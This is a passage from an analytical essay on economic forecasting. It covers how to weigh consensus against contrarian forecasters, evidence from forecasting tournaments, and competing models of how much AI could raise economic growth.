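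Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, reached a similar range using data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Their model treats each country's income as a worldwide trend plus a country-specific gap that shrinks slowly. They forecast that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next century, with a 67% chance of a rate between 1.1% and 3.0%. Income would triple in 100 years at the lower rate and rise nineteenfold at the higher. For the United States, the range over the next 50 years is 0.6% to 2.7%.

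In one model of economic growth, most countries would take between 78 and 502 years to close half of the gap between them and the worldwide trend. Economists often expect poor countries to catch up with rich ones, but a forecaster who expects this to happen by 2100 needs a reason beyond that general expectation.

The width of the growth range depends partly on a judgment that can't be checked against the data. Müller and colleagues had to assume in advance how much the underlying growth rate is likely to drift over the decades, and 118 years of data barely changed that assumption. When they allowed for more drift, the range widened. The central forecast also fell, because the slow growth of recent decades then counted for more.

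Forecasters tend to agree more about the direction of growth than about its range. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, survey other projections and find that they generally show world growth per person continuing to slow. But many different rates are compatible with a slowdown. For years the US government used five scenarios to estimate the damage from carbon emissions, and critics complained that these did not cover the uncertainty about growth. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* instead uses projections that assign probabilities to different paths.

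Statistical ranges for long-run growth describe a future that resembles the past century, so they cannot show how fast the economy would grow if machines could do all human work. A forecaster who expects such machines may reasonably predict growth outside the range, but has to justify that prediction on other grounds.

### Conditional forecasts and risk management

The finance professor John Cochrane thinks economics should not be judged by its predictions of growth or recessions. In *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011), he argues that economists should expect many events to be unpredictable. If people knew that a bank run would happen tomorrow, they would withdraw their money today. Share prices are unpredictable for the same reason.

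Cochrane separates unconditional forecasts from conditional ones. For an unconditional forecast, a past correlation may be enough. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates helps predict recessions, but a government could not prevent a recession by forcing the gap to change, which is an instance of the Lucas critique. Knowing how the economy works doesn't help much with unconditional forecasts because too many unrelated shocks occur, and large models based on economic theory predict no better than simple correlations.

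He thinks economists do better at predicting the effects of a tax, a tariff or a minimum wage. They usually know the direction, though "assigning numbers is a lot harder". The low statistical power of economic studies supports this distinction between direction and size. His main example is Milton Friedman, who in 1968 correctly argued from a few simple principles that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down.

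Cochrane was answering the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) was the lead essay of an exchange on the website Cato Unbound. They drew on Tetlock's finding that "hedgehogs", experts who rely on one big idea, forecast worse than "foxes", who combine many. They argued that economies are complex systems in which a small event can have large effects, so knowing more than a well-informed newspaper reader does little to improve forecasts. They wanted forecasters to track their accuracy and governments to prepare for surprises.

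Both sides therefore favour preparation over a single prediction. Cochrane would list the events that could happen, make a plan for each, and buy protection according to how likely and how painful each would be. Gardner and Tetlock point out that this still requires forecasting. A builder deciding how much to spend on protecting a skyscraper from earthquakes has to estimate the chance of a large earthquake. Similarly, a government could plan an income scheme for a collapse in wages without expecting one, but the amount it should set aside depends on how likely the collapse is.

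They are less willing to accept that hedgehogs are good at conditional forecasts. When a forecast fails, its author can always object that the government did not adopt quite the policy the forecast assumed. They also say that experts predict policy changes no better than they predict economic or military events, and that people overestimate the likelihood of detailed stories. Many people, for example, think a dam collapse causing mass drowning in California is more likely than mass drowning there from any cause.

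The complaint about excuses is good, but the other two don't apply to Cochrane's claim. Someone can say what a tariff would do without predicting whether a government will introduce it. The dam example is about the chance that two things both happen, while a conditional forecast gives the chance of one if the other happens.

Hanson, who also took part in the exchange, proposed that researchers score only the conditional forecasts whose conditions come true. This would be expensive, because if one condition in ten comes true, a study that needs 200 scored forecasts must collect 2,000. Hanson asked whether Cochrane would volunteer for such a study, and Cochrane did not reply in the exchange. Cochrane's claim about hedgehogs is plausible but untested, and Friedman's success is only one case.

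A forecaster who accepts a conditional finding still has to estimate the chance of the condition. Suppose wages have a 90% chance of collapsing if machines can cheaply do every job by 2060, and a 2% chance otherwise. If such machines have a 10% chance of arriving by then, the chance of a collapse is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 11%.

If the machines have a 50% chance of arriving, the overall probability is 46%. Economists may be able to estimate the 90% figure, but not the chance that the machines arrive.

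### Which findings to rely on

For a forecast of next year, a recent trend is often more useful than a theory. Over several decades the order changes, because trends have time to break. From most to least support, a forecaster can rely on:

1. *Accounting relations.* The average wage will still equal output per worker times labour's share of income in 2100. Such relations can expose a forecast that contradicts itself, though they seldom narrow the possibilities much further.
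2. *The direction of an effect, when it follows from theory and economists have tested the theory widely.* One example is that free entry pushes a price towards cost.
3. *Regularities that have lasted a century in many countries.* Growth of about 2% a year is a good central estimate for 25 years. Beyond that it needs a wide range, and it loses most of its value if a new technology removes the conditions behind it.
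4. *The measured size of an effect.* Published figures are often about twice too large, and they describe the technology of their time. A forecast that depends on one should also be worked out with half the published value.
5. *Single studies, and economists' opinions on subjects they have barely researched.* These can suggest what to investigate, but they are too weak to serve as a default.
6. *Predictions of share prices or recessions in a particular year.* Economic theory itself gives reasons to expect these to fail.

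## Whether being right against consensus carries over between fields

Economists' opinions are a weak default on subjects they have barely studied, so a forecaster may want to rely instead on someone who was right against the consensus in another field. This helps only if being right against consensus in one field predicts being right against it in another. The invented figures used earlier to illustrate Yudkowsky's Correct Contrarian Cluster assumed that it does. Under that assumption, one success more than tripled the chance that a person's next claim was true.

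### What a direct test would need

To test whether being right against consensus carries over between fields, a researcher would need people who had taken positions in at least two unrelated fields, a record of what most experts thought at the time, and later evidence that settled who was right. The researcher would calculate how often each person was right when they disagreed with the consensus in one field, such as archaeology, and check whether the people who were right more often there were also right more often in another, such as economics. The researcher would have to count every disagreement that proved wrong and use only positions taken before anyone knew the answers.

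Such a test needs a lot of data. Suppose contrarians are right 30% of the time on average, individuals' true rates typically differ from that by 10 percentage points, and the true rates in the two fields have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If each person has made ten contrarian claims in each field, luck accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in their scores. The correlation between the scores would be about 0.17, and a researcher would need nearly 300 people to have a good chance of detecting it. Few people have made twenty contrarian claims that evidence has since settled.

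Yudkowsky knew of no such survey in 2009, and none of the studies below is one. Forecasting tournaments have collected some of the data needed, though, because the organisers know both each individual's forecast and the crowd's. Someone could take the forecasts that differed from the crowd's by 20 points or more and check whether people who gained by differing on elections also gained by differing on oil prices.

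*Big Data Knows You Like Losers* describes an analysis of grocery-chain data in which customers who bought food products that later failed often picked failures in health and beauty too. The researchers also found signs that some shoppers' purchases predict success, but that connection was weaker. If opinions worked the same way, a contrarian's bad record would carry over between fields better than a good one, and a poll would be most useful for finding people to ignore. The comparison is loose, since a person who enjoys an unpopular product isn't mistaken about anything.

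### Correct extreme forecasts and poor records

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang studied success against consensus within one field, using economists' predictions to the Wall Street Journal about quantities such as inflation and interest rates. The sample was about 50 economists between July 2002 and July 2005, according to a Boston Globe article quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). An outcome counted as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction.

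Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the forecasts of the analyst with the most such calls, six, missed the actual outcomes by 41.5%, while those of the other experts missed by 17.4% on average. The most accurate economists stayed closest to the conventional view.

Sung Won Sohn, one of the successful forecasters, correctly expected high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

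NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the explanation. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to one clue predict them often, and some of those predictions come true.

To see how this selection works, suppose inflation jumps in one year out of ten. Of 100 forecasters, 80 are careful and seldom predict a jump, while the other 20 are reckless and predict one at random in half of all years.

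| Over 100 years | Each careful forecaster | Each reckless forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps predicted | 2 | 50 |
| Predicted jumps that happened | 1 | 5 |
| Jumps missed | 9 | 5 |
| Years with a wrong forecast | 10 | 50 |

When inflation jumps, a careful forecaster has a one-in-ten chance of having predicted it and a reckless one has a one-in-two chance. In a group of 80 careful and 20 reckless forecasters, 8 careful and 10 reckless ones will have been right on average. Reckless forecasters are a fifth of the group but more than half of those who were right. Among forecasters who predicted two jumps in a row, about 86% are reckless.

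In the earlier example about contrarians, two successes made a person 94% likely to be reliable. The results differ because those contrarians had all made the same number of claims, whereas here the reckless forecasters make 25 times as many bold predictions as the careful ones, and an observer who counts only successes doesn't see the failures. An observer with the full record could still tell the two groups apart, because the careful forecasters' predictions of a jump are right half the time and the reckless forecasters' only a tenth of the time.

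The same problem affects any evaluation that looks only at unusual outcomes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecaster's predictions. Across all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. When they scored only roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35.

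Lerch and colleagues advise against selecting cases by what happened, and show that selecting them by what the forecaster predicted does not bias the evaluation. For contrarians, this means recording every contrarian claim a person makes at the time and scoring each one later. Alexander's proposal to subtract a point for each mistaken departure from consensus does roughly this.

Denrell and Fang's result is a strong warning against trusting someone for one famous success, but it is weaker evidence against contrarians in general. It comes from three years of forecasts in one field, and the most striking figure describes a single analyst, though two laboratory experiments had similar results. Someone who seldom disagrees with the consensus, and is usually right when they do, would have few extreme hits and a good record, and the study gives no reason to ignore them.

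FT Alphaville defends bold forecasters on other grounds. In a 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund, the economist Nouriel Roubini warned that a housing collapse would spread through the financial system. The article argues that his reasoning would have been useful even if he had been wrong about how severe the recession would be. This is a good reason to read a contrarian's argument, whether or not the contrarian is generally accurate.

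### One big idea or many small ones

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared experts by how they think. He asked 284 of them for the probabilities of political and economic events up to five years ahead. In 1988, for example, experts considered whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance.

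The foxes, who combined many ideas, were less overconfident than the hedgehogs, who relied on one. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong*, Tetlock describes the high scorers as people who know many small things, distrust grand schemes and are modest about their own forecasting. Their forecasts were still not very good. Alexander, reviewing Tetlock's later work on Slate Star Codex, says a small subset did a little better than chance and calls their success "very moderate".

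Combining several kinds of evidence could plausibly help with many subjects, so Tetlock's comparison of foxes and hedgehogs gives some support to the idea of a general ability to forecast. It gives little support to contrarians who explain everything with one neglected theory. It also doesn't measure success against consensus, since a fox may reach a contrarian conclusion and a hedgehog's big idea may be conventional.

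### How stable forecasting skill is

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers helped lead, gives better evidence that some people forecast consistently well. It entered a forecasting tournament launched in 2011 by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they scored higher than the general population on intelligence and political knowledge.

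The project used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens. If someone gives an outcome a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

Individual differences in forecasting skill were "surprisingly consistent over time". The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on their forecasts and revised them more often.

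The organisers put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, these teams significantly outperformed every other group. People chosen for an unusually good year normally do less well the next, because part of their success was luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters kept up their accuracy for two years, over hundreds of questions on many topics.

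Some of that persistence came from the teams. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, lists finding the best forecasters and placing them together as two of five causes of the project's success.

A later tournament helps to separate skill from these advantages because its organisers assigned forecasters to research groups at random. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) analysed two seasons of its data in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. They found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, but that past accuracy became the better predictor as results accumulated. They also used these measures to give skilled people more weight in a combined forecast, and confirmed on new data that the measures were useful for weighting.

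So accuracy carries over between questions, and to some extent between topics. But this doesn't show that being right against consensus carries over, which Yudkowsky's proposal requires. A person can earn an excellent Brier score by staying near the crowd's estimate and revising it quickly when news arrives. If the crowd gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, everyone who gave the same estimate scores 0.08.

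The questions in the first tournament also resolved within a few weeks to several months, and even Tetlock's earlier questions extended no further than five years. Forecasters can check their mistakes on such short questions and learn from them, which someone forecasting wages in 2060 cannot do.

### Short-run accuracy and views about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has tried to connect short-range and long-range forecasting. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The 169 participants answered questions about the near future and about the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100, and tried to persuade each other.

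They mostly failed to do so. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence of beliefs".

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares each participant's accuracy on these with their estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. So we can't yet use accuracy on the early questions to judge whether the pessimists or the optimists about 2100 are right.

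The study could easily have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.15 in either direction, the threshold for statistical significance in a sample of 169. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a cautious person could do well on those without special insight. Even a strong correlation would show only what accurate people believe about 2100, and they could still be wrong.

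Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. But the errors of superforecasters and specialists differed by subject.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance given to the results on four AI benchmarks | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four occurred |
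| Chance given to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It occurred |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Giving extra weight to technology optimists because of the AI results would therefore have made climate forecasts worse. The AI and climate specialists were presumably mostly different people, so this comparison shows how optimism performed in two fields but doesn't test whether an individual's skill carries over between them.

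Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. This supports starting from a historical regularity when forecasting a few years ahead, though the slow-moving questions favoured both rules.

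In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all of them specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

It is not safe to prefer the sceptics because of their proven records, or the worried group because specialists foresaw AI progress better. The superforecasters earned their records on questions with much shorter time horizons, and predicting a benchmark score is a different task from predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the results will show whether forecasting skill lasts over five to eight years.

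### Why a more extreme average can be more accurate

Researchers who combine forecasts often move the average further from 50%, a step called extremising. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help.

One reason is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the evidence supports odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. One forecaster makes the odds four times too high and says 97%, while another makes them four times too low and says 69%. Their errors are the same size in odds, but their probabilities average only 83%. The median of a large group avoids this problem.

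The other reason is that each person knows only part of the evidence and sensibly hedges. If five people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that favours the event by 3 to 2, each will say 60%. Their average is also 60%, but someone who had all five pieces would multiply the odds and get 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is 88%. If all five had got their evidence from the same newspaper article, 60% would still be the right answer.

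The usual formula turns an average probability *p* into

*p*ᵃ / [*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ].

This is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, the forecast stays the same, and if *a* is 2.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%.

Baron and colleagues studied 80 yes-or-no questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, which had 1,973 forecasters. For each question, they separated forecasters who rated themselves more expert from the rest.

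| Forecast | Best value of *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts' median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts' mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts' median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The non-experts needed a larger adjustment, as the theory predicts for people who think they are missing more information. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose *a* to fit the same questions. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, where the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremising makes such errors worse. If the average is 60% and the event doesn't happen, moving the forecast to 73% raises the Brier score from 0.72 to 1.08.

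Extremising usually lowers the probability of a contrarian claim, because it assumes that the group leans the right way but has been too timid. If experts on average give a claim a 20% chance, extremising with an *a* of 2.5 lowers this to 3%. Someone who trusted the claim's supporters would instead raise the 20%, since pooling contrarian judgments assumes that the group may lean the wrong way.

Nobody has enough scored results from distant forecasts to choose *a*, and most forecasters have read the same few arguments. Even three years can be too far ahead. Setting *a* to 2.5 would have cut the superforecasters' 2.3% probability of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad to less than one in ten thousand.

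### Which pooling to use

The best-supported method is to average the judgments of many people who know different things. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast how 15 versions of an online experiment would turn out. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and were more accurate than those of 96% of the individual experts. An outsider who relied on one impressive expert would very probably have done worse than one who averaged all the forecasts.

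When questions resolve within months, giving more weight to people with good records across all their forecasts improves the group's forecast. Extremising, which moves that forecast closer to 0% or 100%, may help further if past results show that the group is too cautious. A good record of contrarian claims could also justify giving someone extra weight, but only on similar subjects until there is evidence that the skill carries over to others.

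For forecasts decades ahead, the median forecast of several groups with different knowledge, such as growth economists and AI researchers, is a better default than the view of a few successful dissenters. But when the groups disagree as much as they did about AI catastrophe, the result depends largely on how their forecasts are combined. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%. A forecaster should then report both groups' figures, because neither average matches what anyone in the dispute believes.

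## How the choice of default changes forecasts of growth from AI

Economists and AI specialists disagree about how much AI will raise economic output, largely because they start from different defaults. One widely discussed calculation has AI adding about 1% to output over ten years, while an extrapolation from the distant past has the world economy doubling every few weeks. Both forecasts follow from their starting points by simple arithmetic, so it is useful to identify the assumption that produces each one.

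### Adding up cost savings

Suppose a task accounts for 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.5%. Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, lets a forecaster add up such savings across all tasks, as long as each saving is fairly small.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses this theorem with four inputs to forecast AI's effect on the United States over ten years.

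| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of about 19,000 job tasks |
| Share of exposed work worth giving to AI | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Labour cost saved on that work | 27% | Average of 40% in a writing experiment and 14% at a customer-service company |
| Labour's share of total cost | 53.5% | Industry accounts |

Multiplying them gives the gain in productivity:

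0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%.

Acemoglu then lowers his estimate of the productivity gain to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks with clear rules and an obvious measure of success. He guesses that AI would save only 7% of labour costs on harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or advising a client. Companies would also invest in more equipment, so he expects GDP to rise more than productivity, by between 0.93% and 1.16%. He contrasts these figures with Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7% rise in world GDP, and with Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, in which GDP doubles within the decade.

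The result depends mostly on how much work AI affects. The first two inputs limit AI to 4.6% of the economy, so the formula would give a gain of only 4.6% even if AI did all of that work for free. If companies found it worthwhile to use AI for all the exposed work, at the same average saving, the gain would be 2.9%. A forecaster who expects GDP to double must therefore expect AI to do work not on Acemoglu's list, or to do something other than cut the cost of existing tasks.

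Economists who use the same method can also disagree about the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu leaves out gains from better science because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. A Marginal Revolution post with the same title (2024) calls him "the prisoner of his own assumptions" on this point. It argues that if many of the gains arrive in years 10 to 15, his forecast is misleading even if it is literally correct.

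The objection matters more for a forecast to 2060 than for one to 2034. Hulten's theorem is a good default for estimating the effect of a known tool on known tasks. But the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and Acemoglu's exposure ratings cover only that generation of AI and the software people might build on it. His figure is best read as a forecast of what happens if AI stays roughly that capable while companies adopt it.

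### When software does the research

AI could also speed up research on AI itself, which developers call recursive self-improvement. To study this, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin with an equation that the growth economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

*A* is the efficiency of AI software. If it doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a model to a given standard. *L* is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

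growth rate = L^λ / A^β.

If a fixed number of people do the research and β is positive, growth slows as *A* rises. This fits the history of industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Now suppose that software does all the research and the supply of computing power is fixed. In the simplest version of the model, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same computers. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to

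A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress slows, even though software is doing all the research. If the two are equal, efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
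| Time for all ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

If λ − β is 0.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, as in Yudkowsky's example of chip designers who run on their own chips. If λ − β is −0.2, software still becomes a thousand times as efficient, but it takes twenty years.

The forecast therefore depends on whether λ is greater than β, and nobody has measured either exponent well. Past data do allow a rough estimate of their ratio, because if efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the ratio at about 1, the borderline between research speeding up and slowing down. They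 also cite an estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, the ratio would be 2.1 and research would speed up.

Faster progress in software would not necessarily raise GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code run faster, from the broad abilities that customers pay for. The narrow ones are enough for software research to speed itself up. AI might therefore improve very rapidly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, while doing little for work whose results are harder to judge. They think this uneven progress is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

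### When one task stays scarce

A common reason for expecting slow growth is that production requires many different tasks, and the scarcest ones limit the total. Suppose an economy needs two equally important tasks and produces amounts *a* and *b* of them. If output is their harmonic mean, it is

Y = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

If *a* and *b* are both 1, output is 1. Raising *a* to 10 raises output to about 1.8. As *a* grows without limit, 1/*a* approaches zero and output approaches 2. In this model, AI that could do half of the economy's tasks without limit would only double output.

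The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the tasks, which is 0.5 for the harmonic mean. For any elasticity σ below 1, making a share *s* of equally important tasks unlimited multiplies output by

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity | Half of tasks unlimited | 90% unlimited | 99% unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
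| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2, output would only about triple even if AI could do 99% of tasks without limit. If the elasticity is 0.8, output would increase sixteenfold once AI could do half of them without limit. A forecaster who says that bottlenecks will restrain growth is therefore making a claim about this elasticity, or about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

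Charles Jones applies this reasoning in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) and argues that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of these "weak links". *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the paper, gives his example in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula above gives the same figure for an elasticity of 0.2.

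The formula leaves out what happens to the displaced workers. Suppose half the workers in the two-task economy do each task. If AI takes over one task completely and everyone moves to the other, *b* doubles and output rises to 4. At an elasticity of 0.2, the gain would be 138% instead of 19%. The true gain probably lies between these figures, because some office workers would be poor builders or nurses, and the displaced workers would need tools and buildings. But over several decades people can retrain and companies can build, so a long-range forecaster should not assume that displaced workers add nothing.

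Jones also relies on the long record of 2% growth. Desktop computers are about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. This is strong evidence that one input can become very cheap without changing growth, but weaker evidence about AI that could do most of the tasks that computers left to people.

In their paper, Jones and Tonetti replace the 2% trend with a different historical regularity, the rate at which machines have taken over tasks. They estimate that without any new automation after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Machines improved much faster than workers did, so the economy gained by moving more tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks companies automated and when, and describe the numbers as preliminary.

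One economic model includes research, so automation produces ideas that lead to further automation. Its forecasts differ because they extrapolate from different parts of the economy's past. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Both versions treat tasks as weak links, and growth explodes only when machines take over the last task.

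*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to these weak links, as does *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), which criticizes Jones. Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks with a long tail that machines are slow to take over, while the critic expects AI to be general enough to shorten the tail. Past machines, which were built for particular jobs, did leave such a tail. How general AI will be is more a question about the technology than about economics.

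Bottlenecks can slow AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps. If each step uses half the total compute and AI reduces one step's share to zero, efficiency doubles and then stops improving until someone makes the other step more efficient. Research may therefore speed up for a while and slow down again. A forecaster who saw only the first phase could mistake it for the start of an explosion.

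### Earlier accelerations

A forecaster who starts from the historical record can also forecast extreme growth by looking back further than 150 years. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted a series of growth rates to estimates of world output over the past two million years.

| Era | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
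| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another era began with a speed-up in the same range, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson treated this as weak evidence that such an era might begin within a century.

The 6.3-year doubling time comes from the industrial part of Hanson's fitted curve, but the world economy has grown more slowly. With a doubling time of 15 years for the present era, the last speed-up was by a factor of about 60, and the same method gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. This is close to Hanson's later forecast for an economy of brain emulations, which he derived separately, using a growth model.

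The method assumes that a third transition will come and resemble the previous two. Two cases are a very small sample, and the figures for ancient output are rough guesses that rely heavily on population estimates. The method also uses no information about AI. It is mainly useful for showing that steady 2% growth describes one period of history, and that anyone who treats growth above 20% as impossible is ignoring earlier accelerations that were proportionally much larger.

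The table below sets the forecasts side by side.

| Default | Forecast | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's cost savings | GDP about 1% higher after ten years | AI affects only 4.6% of the economy |
| Research feedback | Software progress speeds up or slows down | Whether λ is greater than β |
| Harmonic mean of two tasks | Output at most doubles | The second task stays as scarce as before |
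| Jones and Tonetti, business as a whole | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Machines take over tasks at roughly the past pace |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 | The whole economy automates as computing did |
| Hanson's growth eras | Output doubles within days or months | A third transition resembles the last two |

### Mixing the defaults

A forecaster who finds several of these defaults plausible could give each a probability. For example, they might give a 90% chance that output grows by 2% a year for 30 years and a 10% chance that it grows by 20% a year. Output would end at 1.8 times today's level (1.02³⁰) in the first case and 237 times (1.2³⁰) in the second.

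The median outcome is 1.8, because the slow path has more than half the probability. The mean is

0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 237 ≈ 25.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that output grows 2% a year for the next 30 years, and a 10% chance that it grows 20% a year. Median output after 30 years is then 1.8 times today's level. Mean output is about 25 times today's level, and about 94% of that mean comes from the path with a 10% chance. Averaging the growth rates first gives 3.8% a year, and output of 3.1 times today's level. Two forecasters with these same beliefs could therefore publish numbers that differ by a factor of fourteen, if one reports the median and the other the mean.

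| Chance of 20% growth | Median outcome | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 times | 4 times |
| 5% | 1.8 times | 14 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 25 times |
| 20% | 1.8 times | 49 times |

How much a contrarian claim matters depends on what the forecast is used for. If a forecaster trusts a successful dissenter enough to raise the chance of rapid growth from 10% to 20%, the median stays the same and the mean nearly doubles. That change matters for estimating average future tax revenue, but not for choosing the single most likely path.

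The mean can also be misleading, since people probably gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. If a forecaster values every doubling of output equally, the 90/10 gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed rise to 2.9 times today's level. It is usually better to publish the two paths and their probabilities, because readers can then calculate whichever average suits their decision.

### What people predict when asked

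The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

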